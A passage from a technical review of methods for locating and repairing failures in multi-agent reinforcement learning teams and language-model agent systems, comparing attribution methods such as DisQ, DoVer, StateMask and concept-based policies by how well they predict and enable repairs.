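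The second reading fits MADDPG better, because a hidden weakness ought to cause harm at some point and the experiment doesn't show any. HATRPO differs in Simple Spread, where the critical moment had the worse reward measure in 62.3% and 56.6% of comparisons. With thousands of comparisons, those rates are too far from 50% to be chance. The links there seem to carry some information about the team's results, though much less than about instability. In StarCraft, the figure was 52.7% across 600 comparisons, which could easily be chance.

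These percentages also ignore the size of the effect. If the team lost 5 more points at the critical moment in 48.4% of comparisons and 1 fewer in the rest, it would lose 1.9 more points there on average, and the links would predict danger well after all. Reporting the average difference in return would show whether this is the case. Critical moments may also tend to come early, while the agents are still moving towards their landmarks. Choosing both moments from the same part of the episode would remove that difference, and running every episode to its end would show whether the instability leads to collisions or defeats.

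Some evidence from another field suggests that unstable agents are often, but not always, the ones responsible for a failure. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied simulated economies, markets and social networks of language-model agents. Tang, Mei and colleagues reran each simulation with some of the agents' actions replaced by safe ones, and calculated a Shapley value for each action's contribution to an extreme event, such as a market crash. In the economic simulation, the correlation between an agent's contribution and its instability averaged between 0.68 and 0.85, depending on the language model. In the social network, it ranged from −0.13 to 0.65.

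### Failures that belong to no single agent

Some failures have no Patient-0, meaning no single agent started them. For example, two agents may both follow their policies and head for the same landmark, leaving another uncovered. Either agent's choice would have been right if the other had gone elsewhere.

In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) call it a coordination failure when agents make incompatible choices even though each does what its own value estimates recommend. Their method, DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), looks for starting positions likely to lead to such failures.

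The agents share a reward, so they should expect roughly the same return from the same situation. DisQ takes the value each agent gives its best action, $Q_i^{\max}$, and adds up the differences over all pairs of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s) \right|$$

If one agent predicts a return of 100 and its only teammate predicts 20, $D(s)$ is 80. This $D(s)$ is unrelated to the $D_{ij}$ of the Patient-0 method. DisQ flags a starting state when $D(s)$ is above a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set at the 90th percentile of 25 trial episodes. The tester then runs episodes only from the flagged states. Checking a state takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.

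The reasoning works only if each $Q_i$ estimates the team's return. This holds in these experiments, where the agents learn by ordinary Q-learning, with either a separate network for each agent or one network for all of them. It would not hold for a team trained with QMIX, where each $Q_i$ is only a utility and a large gap may mean nothing. DisQ also doesn't help when all the agents share a critic, because their estimates would always agree.

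Even with suitable values, agents can disagree for good reasons. In Simple Speaker Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the goal and has to tell the other, which moves. The speaker may expect a different return just because it knows more than the listener.

### What DisQ found

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in eight settings, each with separate and with shared networks, for 16 combinations. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was no higher than the 5th percentile for random starting states. They added DisQ to two ways of generating starting states: random choice and a genetic search, which keeps the states that led to the lowest rewards, then mixes and alters them. The table gives the share of episodes that failed.

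| Task | Networks | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | Separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents | Separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | Separate | 5.0% | 8.4% | 13.0% | 11.7% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | Shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

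Comparing random choice with and without DisQ is the clearest test of whether disagreement contains useful information. Adding DisQ to random choice significantly raised the failure rate in 10 of the 16 combinations, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3, and significantly lowered it in one. Adding it to the genetic search raised the failure rate in eight combinations and lowered it in the other eight. Gross and colleagues conclude that DisQ improves both kinds of search in most cases, but this overstates its benefit to the genetic search if the aim is to find failures.

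DisQ's main advantage is that it needs fewer episodes. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, the genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random choice needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. This matters if each episode takes an hour on real robots, but if episodes take a fraction of a second, running them all will usually find more failures.

Greater disagreement also seems to predict a worse result. When Gross and colleagues raised the threshold in steps in two-agent Simple Spread, the average reward of the selected episodes almost always fell. With random choice, the rank correlation between threshold and reward was −0.95 for shared networks and −1.00 for separate ones.

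### Where DisQ fails

DisQ can help only if the starting state affects the result. The agents' starting positions explained 7.0% of the variation in reward in two-agent Simple Spread, but 0.4% in Knight Wizard Zombies, a game where two agents hold off zombies. In Knight Wizard Zombies, no method found many more failures than random choice did.

Many failures also develop too late for a check at the start to catch them. Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes of two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, and 291 failed. Only 22.3% of the failures began with a gap above the threshold, though this is about twice the roughly 10% expected by construction. In 59.5% the gap exceeded the threshold later, and in 18.2% it never did.

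Watching for gaps throughout the episode would catch more failures but also produce many false alarms. A gap appeared at some point in 81.8% of the failures and in 37.6% of the other episodes. Since failures made up about 6% of episodes, only about one in eight episodes with an alarm would end in failure. With a shared network, watching throughout the episode would be useless in this task, because gaps appeared in 26.2% of failures and 25.2% of other episodes.

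The signal is also unreliable when agents are poorly trained. In two-agent Simple Spread with a shared network, DisQ added to random choice found failures in 2.7% of episodes after 10 million training steps, about half the normal rate, and in 7.7% after 100 million. DisQ is therefore least dependable on unfinished policies, which are likely to need the most testing.

It is also unclear whether DisQ finds coordination failures specifically. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that one agent playing badly can also cause a low reward. They do show that low rewards and coordination problems are correlated. With separate networks in two-agent Simple Spread, agents collided in 47.6% of failures and 21.7% of other episodes. But those episodes came from random starting states, so the figures don't show whether the failures DisQ selects involve more collisions than other failures.

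One of the examples suggests a different explanation. Two agents expected a return of about −40, and their estimates differed by 4.5, above the threshold of 3.79. The actual return was −83, so both agents were wrong by about 43, nearly ten times the difference between their estimates. Their disagreement may therefore be a sign that the networks are unreliable in that state, for whatever reason. To check, one could train several networks for the same agent and measure how much they disagree. If this measure found as many failures, the disagreement between agents would probably be detecting unfamiliar situations rather than a lack of coordination.

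Rerunning a flagged episode would give more direct evidence. The tester could change the first agent's choice of landmark in one rerun and the second agent's in another. If each change alone prevented the failure, blaming only one agent would be arbitrary.

### Teams of language-model agents

Researchers who study teams of language-model agents have mostly tried to trace each failure to a single agent. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Who&When benchmark, built from 184 annotated failures in 127 systems. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success, but three experts identified these errors by reading logs, without rerunning the tasks. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

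Later methods build causal graphs from the logs. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a step accuracy of up to 36.2%. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached 52.0% on automatically generated teams and 29.3% on a hand-built one with longer logs. These scores measure agreement with the experts' labels, which can be doubtful. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and found the label uncertain in 14, often because a run contained several attempts, each with its own mistake.

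DoVer tests a diagnosis by picking a suspect step in each attempt, rewriting the coordinating agent's plan or instruction there, and rerunning the task from that point three times. A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly carry out the new instruction but make little or no progress.

| Tasks | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive | Successful reruns |
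|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% | 17.6% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% | 17.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% | 27.5% |

In a set of mathematics problems, 49.0% of reruns succeeded. All these figures are per attempt, not per failed task, and a failed task in the table had 2.5 to 4 attempts on average. Many results were inconclusive because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction, such as scrolling to the bottom of a page.

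DoVer's main experiments don't include reruns without an edit, which might sometimes succeed by luck. If 20% of unedited reruns succeeded, about 10% of diagnoses would pass the test even if every edit were useless.

A rerun also has to start from the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of an agent test environment. The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Copies restored from the same state all agreed, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. The saved states omitted the position in the random number stream, and restoring it removed every difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also reviewed rerun methods, including DoVer, and found none with a reported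 measurement of how faithfully its reruns reproduce the original.

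## Why an explanation can pass the tests and still not give control

An engineer can know where a failure began and still not know how to prevent it. Most of DoVer's reruns failed even with a new instruction at the suspect step. Similarly, importance scores can correctly identify the agent or time step on which the return depends without giving anyone control, meaning the ability to produce a chosen change in behaviour. An attacker doesn't need that ability, because almost any disruption is enough.

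### Attack and repair in the same games

Cheng and colleagues used StateMask to attack and repair the same agents. The table gives the changes in win rate in percentage points. The last two columns estimate how far each agent's win rate was below 100% and how much of that gap the repair closed.

| Game | Attack | Repair | Room to gain | Share gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.90 | +1.87 | About 9 | About 20% |
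| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.93 | +2.42 | About 38 | About 6% |
| Connect 4 | −35.37 | +2.40 | At most 9 | At least 25% |
| DouDizhu | −29.94 | +0.47 | About 25 to 60 | 2% or less |

The estimates come from other figures in the StateMask paper. The Pong agent's average reward was 0.906, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so it won about 91% of its games. In Connect 4 the average discounted reward was 0.91 out of 1, so the agent must have won at least 91% of its games. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, three attacks at the 30% level all stopped at a drop of about 61.9 points, presumably because the agent had no wins left. The range for DouDizhu is wide because the paper gives the reward for a loss as 0 in one place and −1 in another.

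The attacks moved the win rate 15 to 64 times as far as the repairs did, partly because well-trained agents have little left to gain. An agent that wins 91% of its games can lose 91 percentage points but gain only 9, and closing a fifth of that gap is a respectable result. This explains the results in You-Shall-Not-Pass and DouDizhu much less well, since the agents in both games lost often and the repairs recovered few of those losses. Some of the losses may have been unavoidable, though, because a DouDizhu player with a bad hand will often lose however well it plays.

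The other likely reason is that breaking a policy requires only knowing where to intervene, while improving it also requires finding a better action. An agent in Pong has six actions. If only one of the other five is better than its usual choice, a random replacement has a one in five chance of helping. If the agent needs a better action at five steps in a row, a random sequence has a one in 3,125 chance of getting all five right.

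Chen and colleagues' results with teams are much less lopsided. Attacking the agents that EMAI picked lowered return by 0.9 to 10 times as much as patching them raised it. On 1c3s5z, the patch raised return slightly more (0.75) than the attack lowered it (0.68). The smaller ratios may just reflect a weaker attack, because EMAI's attack added noise to observations, which is milder than forcing random actions. The teams also had room to improve. A StarCraft win is worth about 20, so a team that gained 0.92 on 8m can't have been winning every battle. The smaller ratios therefore don't show that EMAI gives more control than StateMask.

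### Repairing weaker agents

If lack of room to improve were the main problem, the same repair should help a weaker agent much more. Cheng and colleagues tested this with agents taken from halfway through training in three games, and with the weakest of three published kickers in the penalty-kick game Kick-And-Defend.

| Game | Well-trained agent, StateMask | Weaker agent, StateMask | Weaker agent, other explanations |
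|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.87 | +13.60 | +5.40 to +12.00 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +1.37 | +10.26 | +4.78 to +8.43 |
| Connect 4 | +2.40 | +37.60 | +24.80 to +36.20 |
| Breakthrough | Not tried | +69.00 | +65.80 to +68.80 |

The gains were 7 to 16 times larger in the three games where a comparison is possible, so room to improve clearly matters. But a half-trained agent would probably improve with almost any further training. In Breakthrough, the four explanations led to gains within 3.2 points of each other, with standard deviations of about 3, so it hardly mattered which one chose the steps. In Pong, StateMask's repair gained more than twice as much as EDGE's, but only 1.6 points more than a value-based method's. Cheng and colleagues didn't include controls that trained from random steps or from the start of the game, so we can't tell how much of the gain in any game came from the explanation.

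A result from Cheng and colleagues' later work on RICE suggests that how an agent learns new actions can matter as much as where it learns them. They started with a simulated one-legged robot trained with an algorithm called SAC. Its performance stayed about the same with more SAC training, but improved when they switched to a different algorithm, PPO.

### When the explanation suggested a remedy

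Guo and colleagues' work on EDGE provides the clearest case of an explanation leading to a large repair. An earlier group had shown how to train a hostile blocker for You-Shall-Not-Pass that wins without really blocking the runner. The blocker falls to the ground on purpose, and its strange movements cause the runner to fall too.

Guo and colleagues compared EDGE's explanations of games that the runner won and lost against this blocker. The steps with the strange movements had the highest importance in the lost games, while similar movements had much less importance in the games the runner won. They guessed that the runner would do better if it couldn't see the blocker at these critical steps, so they hid the blocker from its observations. The win rate rose by 35.30 points. When they chose the steps with each of four other explanation methods instead, it rose by 8.54 to 25.42 points.

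EDGE's look-up table of random actions had gained only 2.91 points for a runner in the same game. The blinded runner had far more to gain because it was losing to an opponent designed to beat it. It also didn't need to learn anything new, because it could already run and only had to stop reacting to a distraction. So neither of the obstacles to repair was present. The explanation helped, but a person had to compare the won and lost games and come up with the idea of blinding. Someone with only the scores could just as easily have retrained the runner at those steps.

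One control would be to hide the blocker for the whole game. If this also gained 35 points, the choice of steps would matter little, although the explanation would still have led to the right remedy. A blinded runner should also play against ordinary blockers, since it may run straight into them.

### An experiment to separate the two accounts

A researcher could weaken a good team on purpose to find out whether repairs fail because the team has little room to improve or because the repair has no better action to substitute. For example, the researcher could make one marine retreat whenever its health falls below half. The researcher would then know where the fault is, how much it lowers the return, and, from the original policy, which actions would fix it.

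After scoring the weakened team afresh, the researcher would repair the top-ranked agent, a random agent and all the agents, with the same amount of training each time. A second set of repairs would skip the training and use the original policy's actions. Suppose the original team earns 19 and the weakened one earns 14. The changes in return might look like this:

| Agents repaired | Actions learned by training | Actions from the original policy |
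|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked agent | +0.5 | +4.0 |
| Random agent | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| All agents | +1.0 | +5.0 |

In this invented case, the ranking identified the right agent, but training did not find the right actions for it. If training had gained 4.0 at the top-ranked agent as well, lack of room for improvement would better explain the small gains in strong teams. If restoring a random agent had gained as much as restoring the top-ranked one, the ranking would be useless for repair, even if it guided attacks well. Repeating the experiment with milder and more severe faults would show whether repairs close a steady share of the gap or work well only when the team is very weak.

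### What the scores leave out

Even with plenty of room and a good source of actions, an importance score leaves out information that a repair depends on, including whether the agent is doing well or badly. The RRD doesn't show this either. In Connect 4, StateMask gave a high score to a strong agent's opening move in the centre column, which usually brings an advantage. It also gave a high score to a half-trained agent's second-to-last move, in the seventh column, after which the agent could no longer avoid defeat. Cheng and colleagues could tell the good move from the bad one by analysing the board, which would be much harder in a battle between 57 marines.

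A repair may also require several agents to change together. Suppose two robots have to carry a table through one of two doors. The return is 0.6 if both go left, 1.0 if both go right, and zero if they split up. They have learned to go left. Choosing one robot's door at random lowers the return by 0.3 on average, so each robot is important, and a masking test would confirm it. But sending only one robot to the right reduces the return to zero. Neither robot can improve the return alone, although together they could raise it by 0.4. In cases like this, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that measuring one agent at a time assigns no blame to any agent.

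The outcome also depends on how the second robot reacts. If it has learned to follow the first, redirecting the first is enough. If it has learned that the first always goes left, it will go left whatever the first does. Masking gives little information about which will happen, because a first robot that acts at random at every step gives the second nothing to follow.

Finally, the scores describe the policy before the repair. If a patch teaches a striker to pass instead of shooting, the player who receives the ball becomes critical, but the old scores still identify the striker as critical. RICE has this weakness because it trains the mask once and doesn't update it as the agent improves. Retraining the mask halfway through a repair would show whether the critical states had changed.

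RICE's theoretical guarantee doesn't remove the problem. Cheng and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the repaired agent can fall short of the best policy. Starting training from states the best policy would visit lowers this limit, but doesn't necessarily reduce the actual shortfall. To show that critical states are good starting points, they assume that a policy with a higher return always covers the best policy's states at least as well. An agent that has found a decent route quite different from the best one would break this assumption.

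### Saliency maps in Atari games

Other kinds of explanation can also predict one thing without being useful for another. In the Patient-0 experiments, links between agents predicted instability, but under MADDPG they predicted harm to the reward only about as well as chance. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found something similar with saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps, and only three of those claims came with more direct experimental evidence.

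Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of their own by changing the state of the game instead of individual pixels. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, saliency maps highlight gaps in the wall, and people often conclude that the agent aims for them. If it does, a gap should stay salient when the whole wall moves sideways. But the gap became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right, so the highlighting depended largely on location.

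In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse to varying degrees, but the saliency maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 across the four interventions and was statistically significant for only one. In another test, moving enemies closer to the player had almost no effect on how salient they were.

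The saliency maps were still of some use because they pointed to the score display, which few people would have suspected the agent was using. The drop in performance shows that it was. But the maps didn't show how the agent used the display, and anyone who relied on them to predict the effect of changing it would have been wrong. For this reason, Atrey and colleagues call saliency maps an exploratory tool. Their experiments cover two fairly deterministic games and one training algorithm, so results may differ somewhat for other agents.

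### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly whether finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. The study used causal tracing to locate facts in the language model GPT-J. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the model's original internal activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

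A separate method, ROME, changes the weights in one layer so that the model gives a new answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effect. Over 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

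ROME's edits achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success. Tracing did predict success on an editing task they designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

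Many researchers check a localisation by editing the place it identifies and seeing whether behaviour changes. A successful edit doesn't show that the place was necessary, that it was the best one, or that stronger localisation leads to better edits. The same objection applies to patching only the agent that EMAI ranks highest. On 27m_vs_30m, patching the marines that other methods chose achieved most of the same gain.

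### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should judge explanations of language models by whether they allow useful interventions. It compares four methods that translate a model's internal activity into features a person can read. Two, logit lens and tuned lens, express that activity as scores for words. The other two are probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept, and sparse autoencoders, which learn thousands of features that someone then has to label.

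For each method, Bhalla and colleagues increased the strength of one feature, such as "coffee" or "chess", translated the result back into the model's internal activity and let the model continue writing. They used 210 open-ended prompts and four models, and measured how often the text mentioned the topic and whether it still made sense. The two lenses did best. They attribute the probes' results to spurious correlations and the autoencoders' results to wrong labels. All the methods tended to make the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

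These tests were meant to be easy, with simple topics and prompts that leave room for those topics, so the methods would probably do worse on harder tests. The comparison with prompting is the part most worth copying. For a team of agents, the equivalent of prompting is ordinary further training, which needs no explanation.

Two recent papers set stricter tests of control. *ObserverBench* (2026) tests whether an estimate of how a model works leads to better choices of intervention. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes six measurements for interventions inside a model. The table shows how each might apply to a patch that makes marines keep further apart.

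| Measurement | Equivalent for the marines |
|---|---|
| Reachability | Can the patch produce the spacing the engineer wants? |
| Signed reversal | Does reversing the patch bring the marines closer together? |
| Dose response | Does a stronger patch increase the spacing steadily? |
| Feedback controllability | Can the engineer reach a new target by measuring and adjusting? |
| Off-target preservation | Do the marines still choose targets as well as before? |
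| Held-out reuse | Does the patch work in battles not used to build it? |

Masking would fail at the second row, since a random action has no opposite. An attack that ruins the team's return may pass none of the six, because it isn't designed to produce any particular behaviour.

### Policies with concepts that people can overwrite

Another approach builds the means of control into the policy. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams to defend a goal against attackers in a game of tag. Each defender's network first estimates five concepts: whether an attacker is in range, which strategy the attackers are following, which attacker to chase, and the attackers' orientations and positions. In the "hard" version of the network, the defender chooses its action from these estimates alone, so correcting a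 wrong estimate can change what it does.

The table shows the share of two-against-two games the defenders won when a program overwrote wrong estimates with the true values at every step.

| Concepts corrected | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Range, strategy and target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Orientation and position | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All except strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 |
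| All five | 0.84 | 0.95 |

In simulation the estimates were already good, so there was little to correct. On real robots, which move differently from the simulated ones, they were often badly wrong. Correcting all five estimates raised the defenders' wins from 5 to 19 out of 20 games, a difference far too large to be chance. This repair had plenty of room for improvement and used the correct values, both of which StateMask's repair lacked.

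Partial corrections were less reliable. Correcting orientation, position, range and target seemed to do worse than correcting only orientation and position, though the difference was only 12 wins against 16. Zabounidis and colleagues think the extra corrections made the uncorrected strategy estimates worse. In a separate test over 1,000 simulated games, forcing both defenders to chase the same attacker lowered their win rate. Either defender could sensibly have chased that attacker, but one of them needed to watch the other attacker.

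A "soft" version of the network also lets information bypass the concepts. On the real robots, it won 2 games out of 20 without corrections and none with them. The bypass may explain this result, because nobody can correct the information that passes through it. But the soft version also had no concepts for orientation and position, and correcting only the other three concepts didn't help the hard version either.

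Overwriting concepts also gave control in the stricter sense. When Zabounidis and colleagues set the strategy estimate to "left" or "right", the defenders moved to that side, and when they set the range estimate to "in range", the defenders tried to tag much more often. However, a person has to choose the concepts before training, so the method can't explain or repair a team already trained without them. Correcting the robots also required the true positions, which came from a motion-capture system.

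### What an explanation is worth without control

An explanation that doesn't help anyone repair a policy can still help with diagnosis. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives the example of two agents that collide. If their policies work through concepts, an engineer can check each agent's estimate of where the other was to see which was wrong. The engineer may then find a faulty sensor, which no change to the policy would have fixed. In RICE's malware task, the explanation led Cheng and colleagues to a mistake in the reward, and correcting it helped more than repairing the agent had.

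Importance scores can also inform decisions that don't change the policy. An operator who knows that one robot is critical during loading can schedule its maintenance for another time or keep a spare nearby. These uses require the score to accurately predict what happens when the robot fails, which masking and similar tests can check fairly well. They don't require anyone to know a better action. An explanation that fails Bhalla and colleagues' test may therefore still be good enough for these purposes, although they are right that control is a common reason for wanting explanations.

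Another such use is deciding where to look for a fault, which a researcher could test without repairing anything. The researcher would plant a fault in one of 27 marines and have people inspect them in the explanation's order of importance until they find it. Searching in random order takes 14 inspections on average. A ranking that reduced this to 4 would save a lot of work even if nobody yet knew how to fix the marine, but one that reduced it only to 13 would barely help find this kind of fault, whatever its fidelity.
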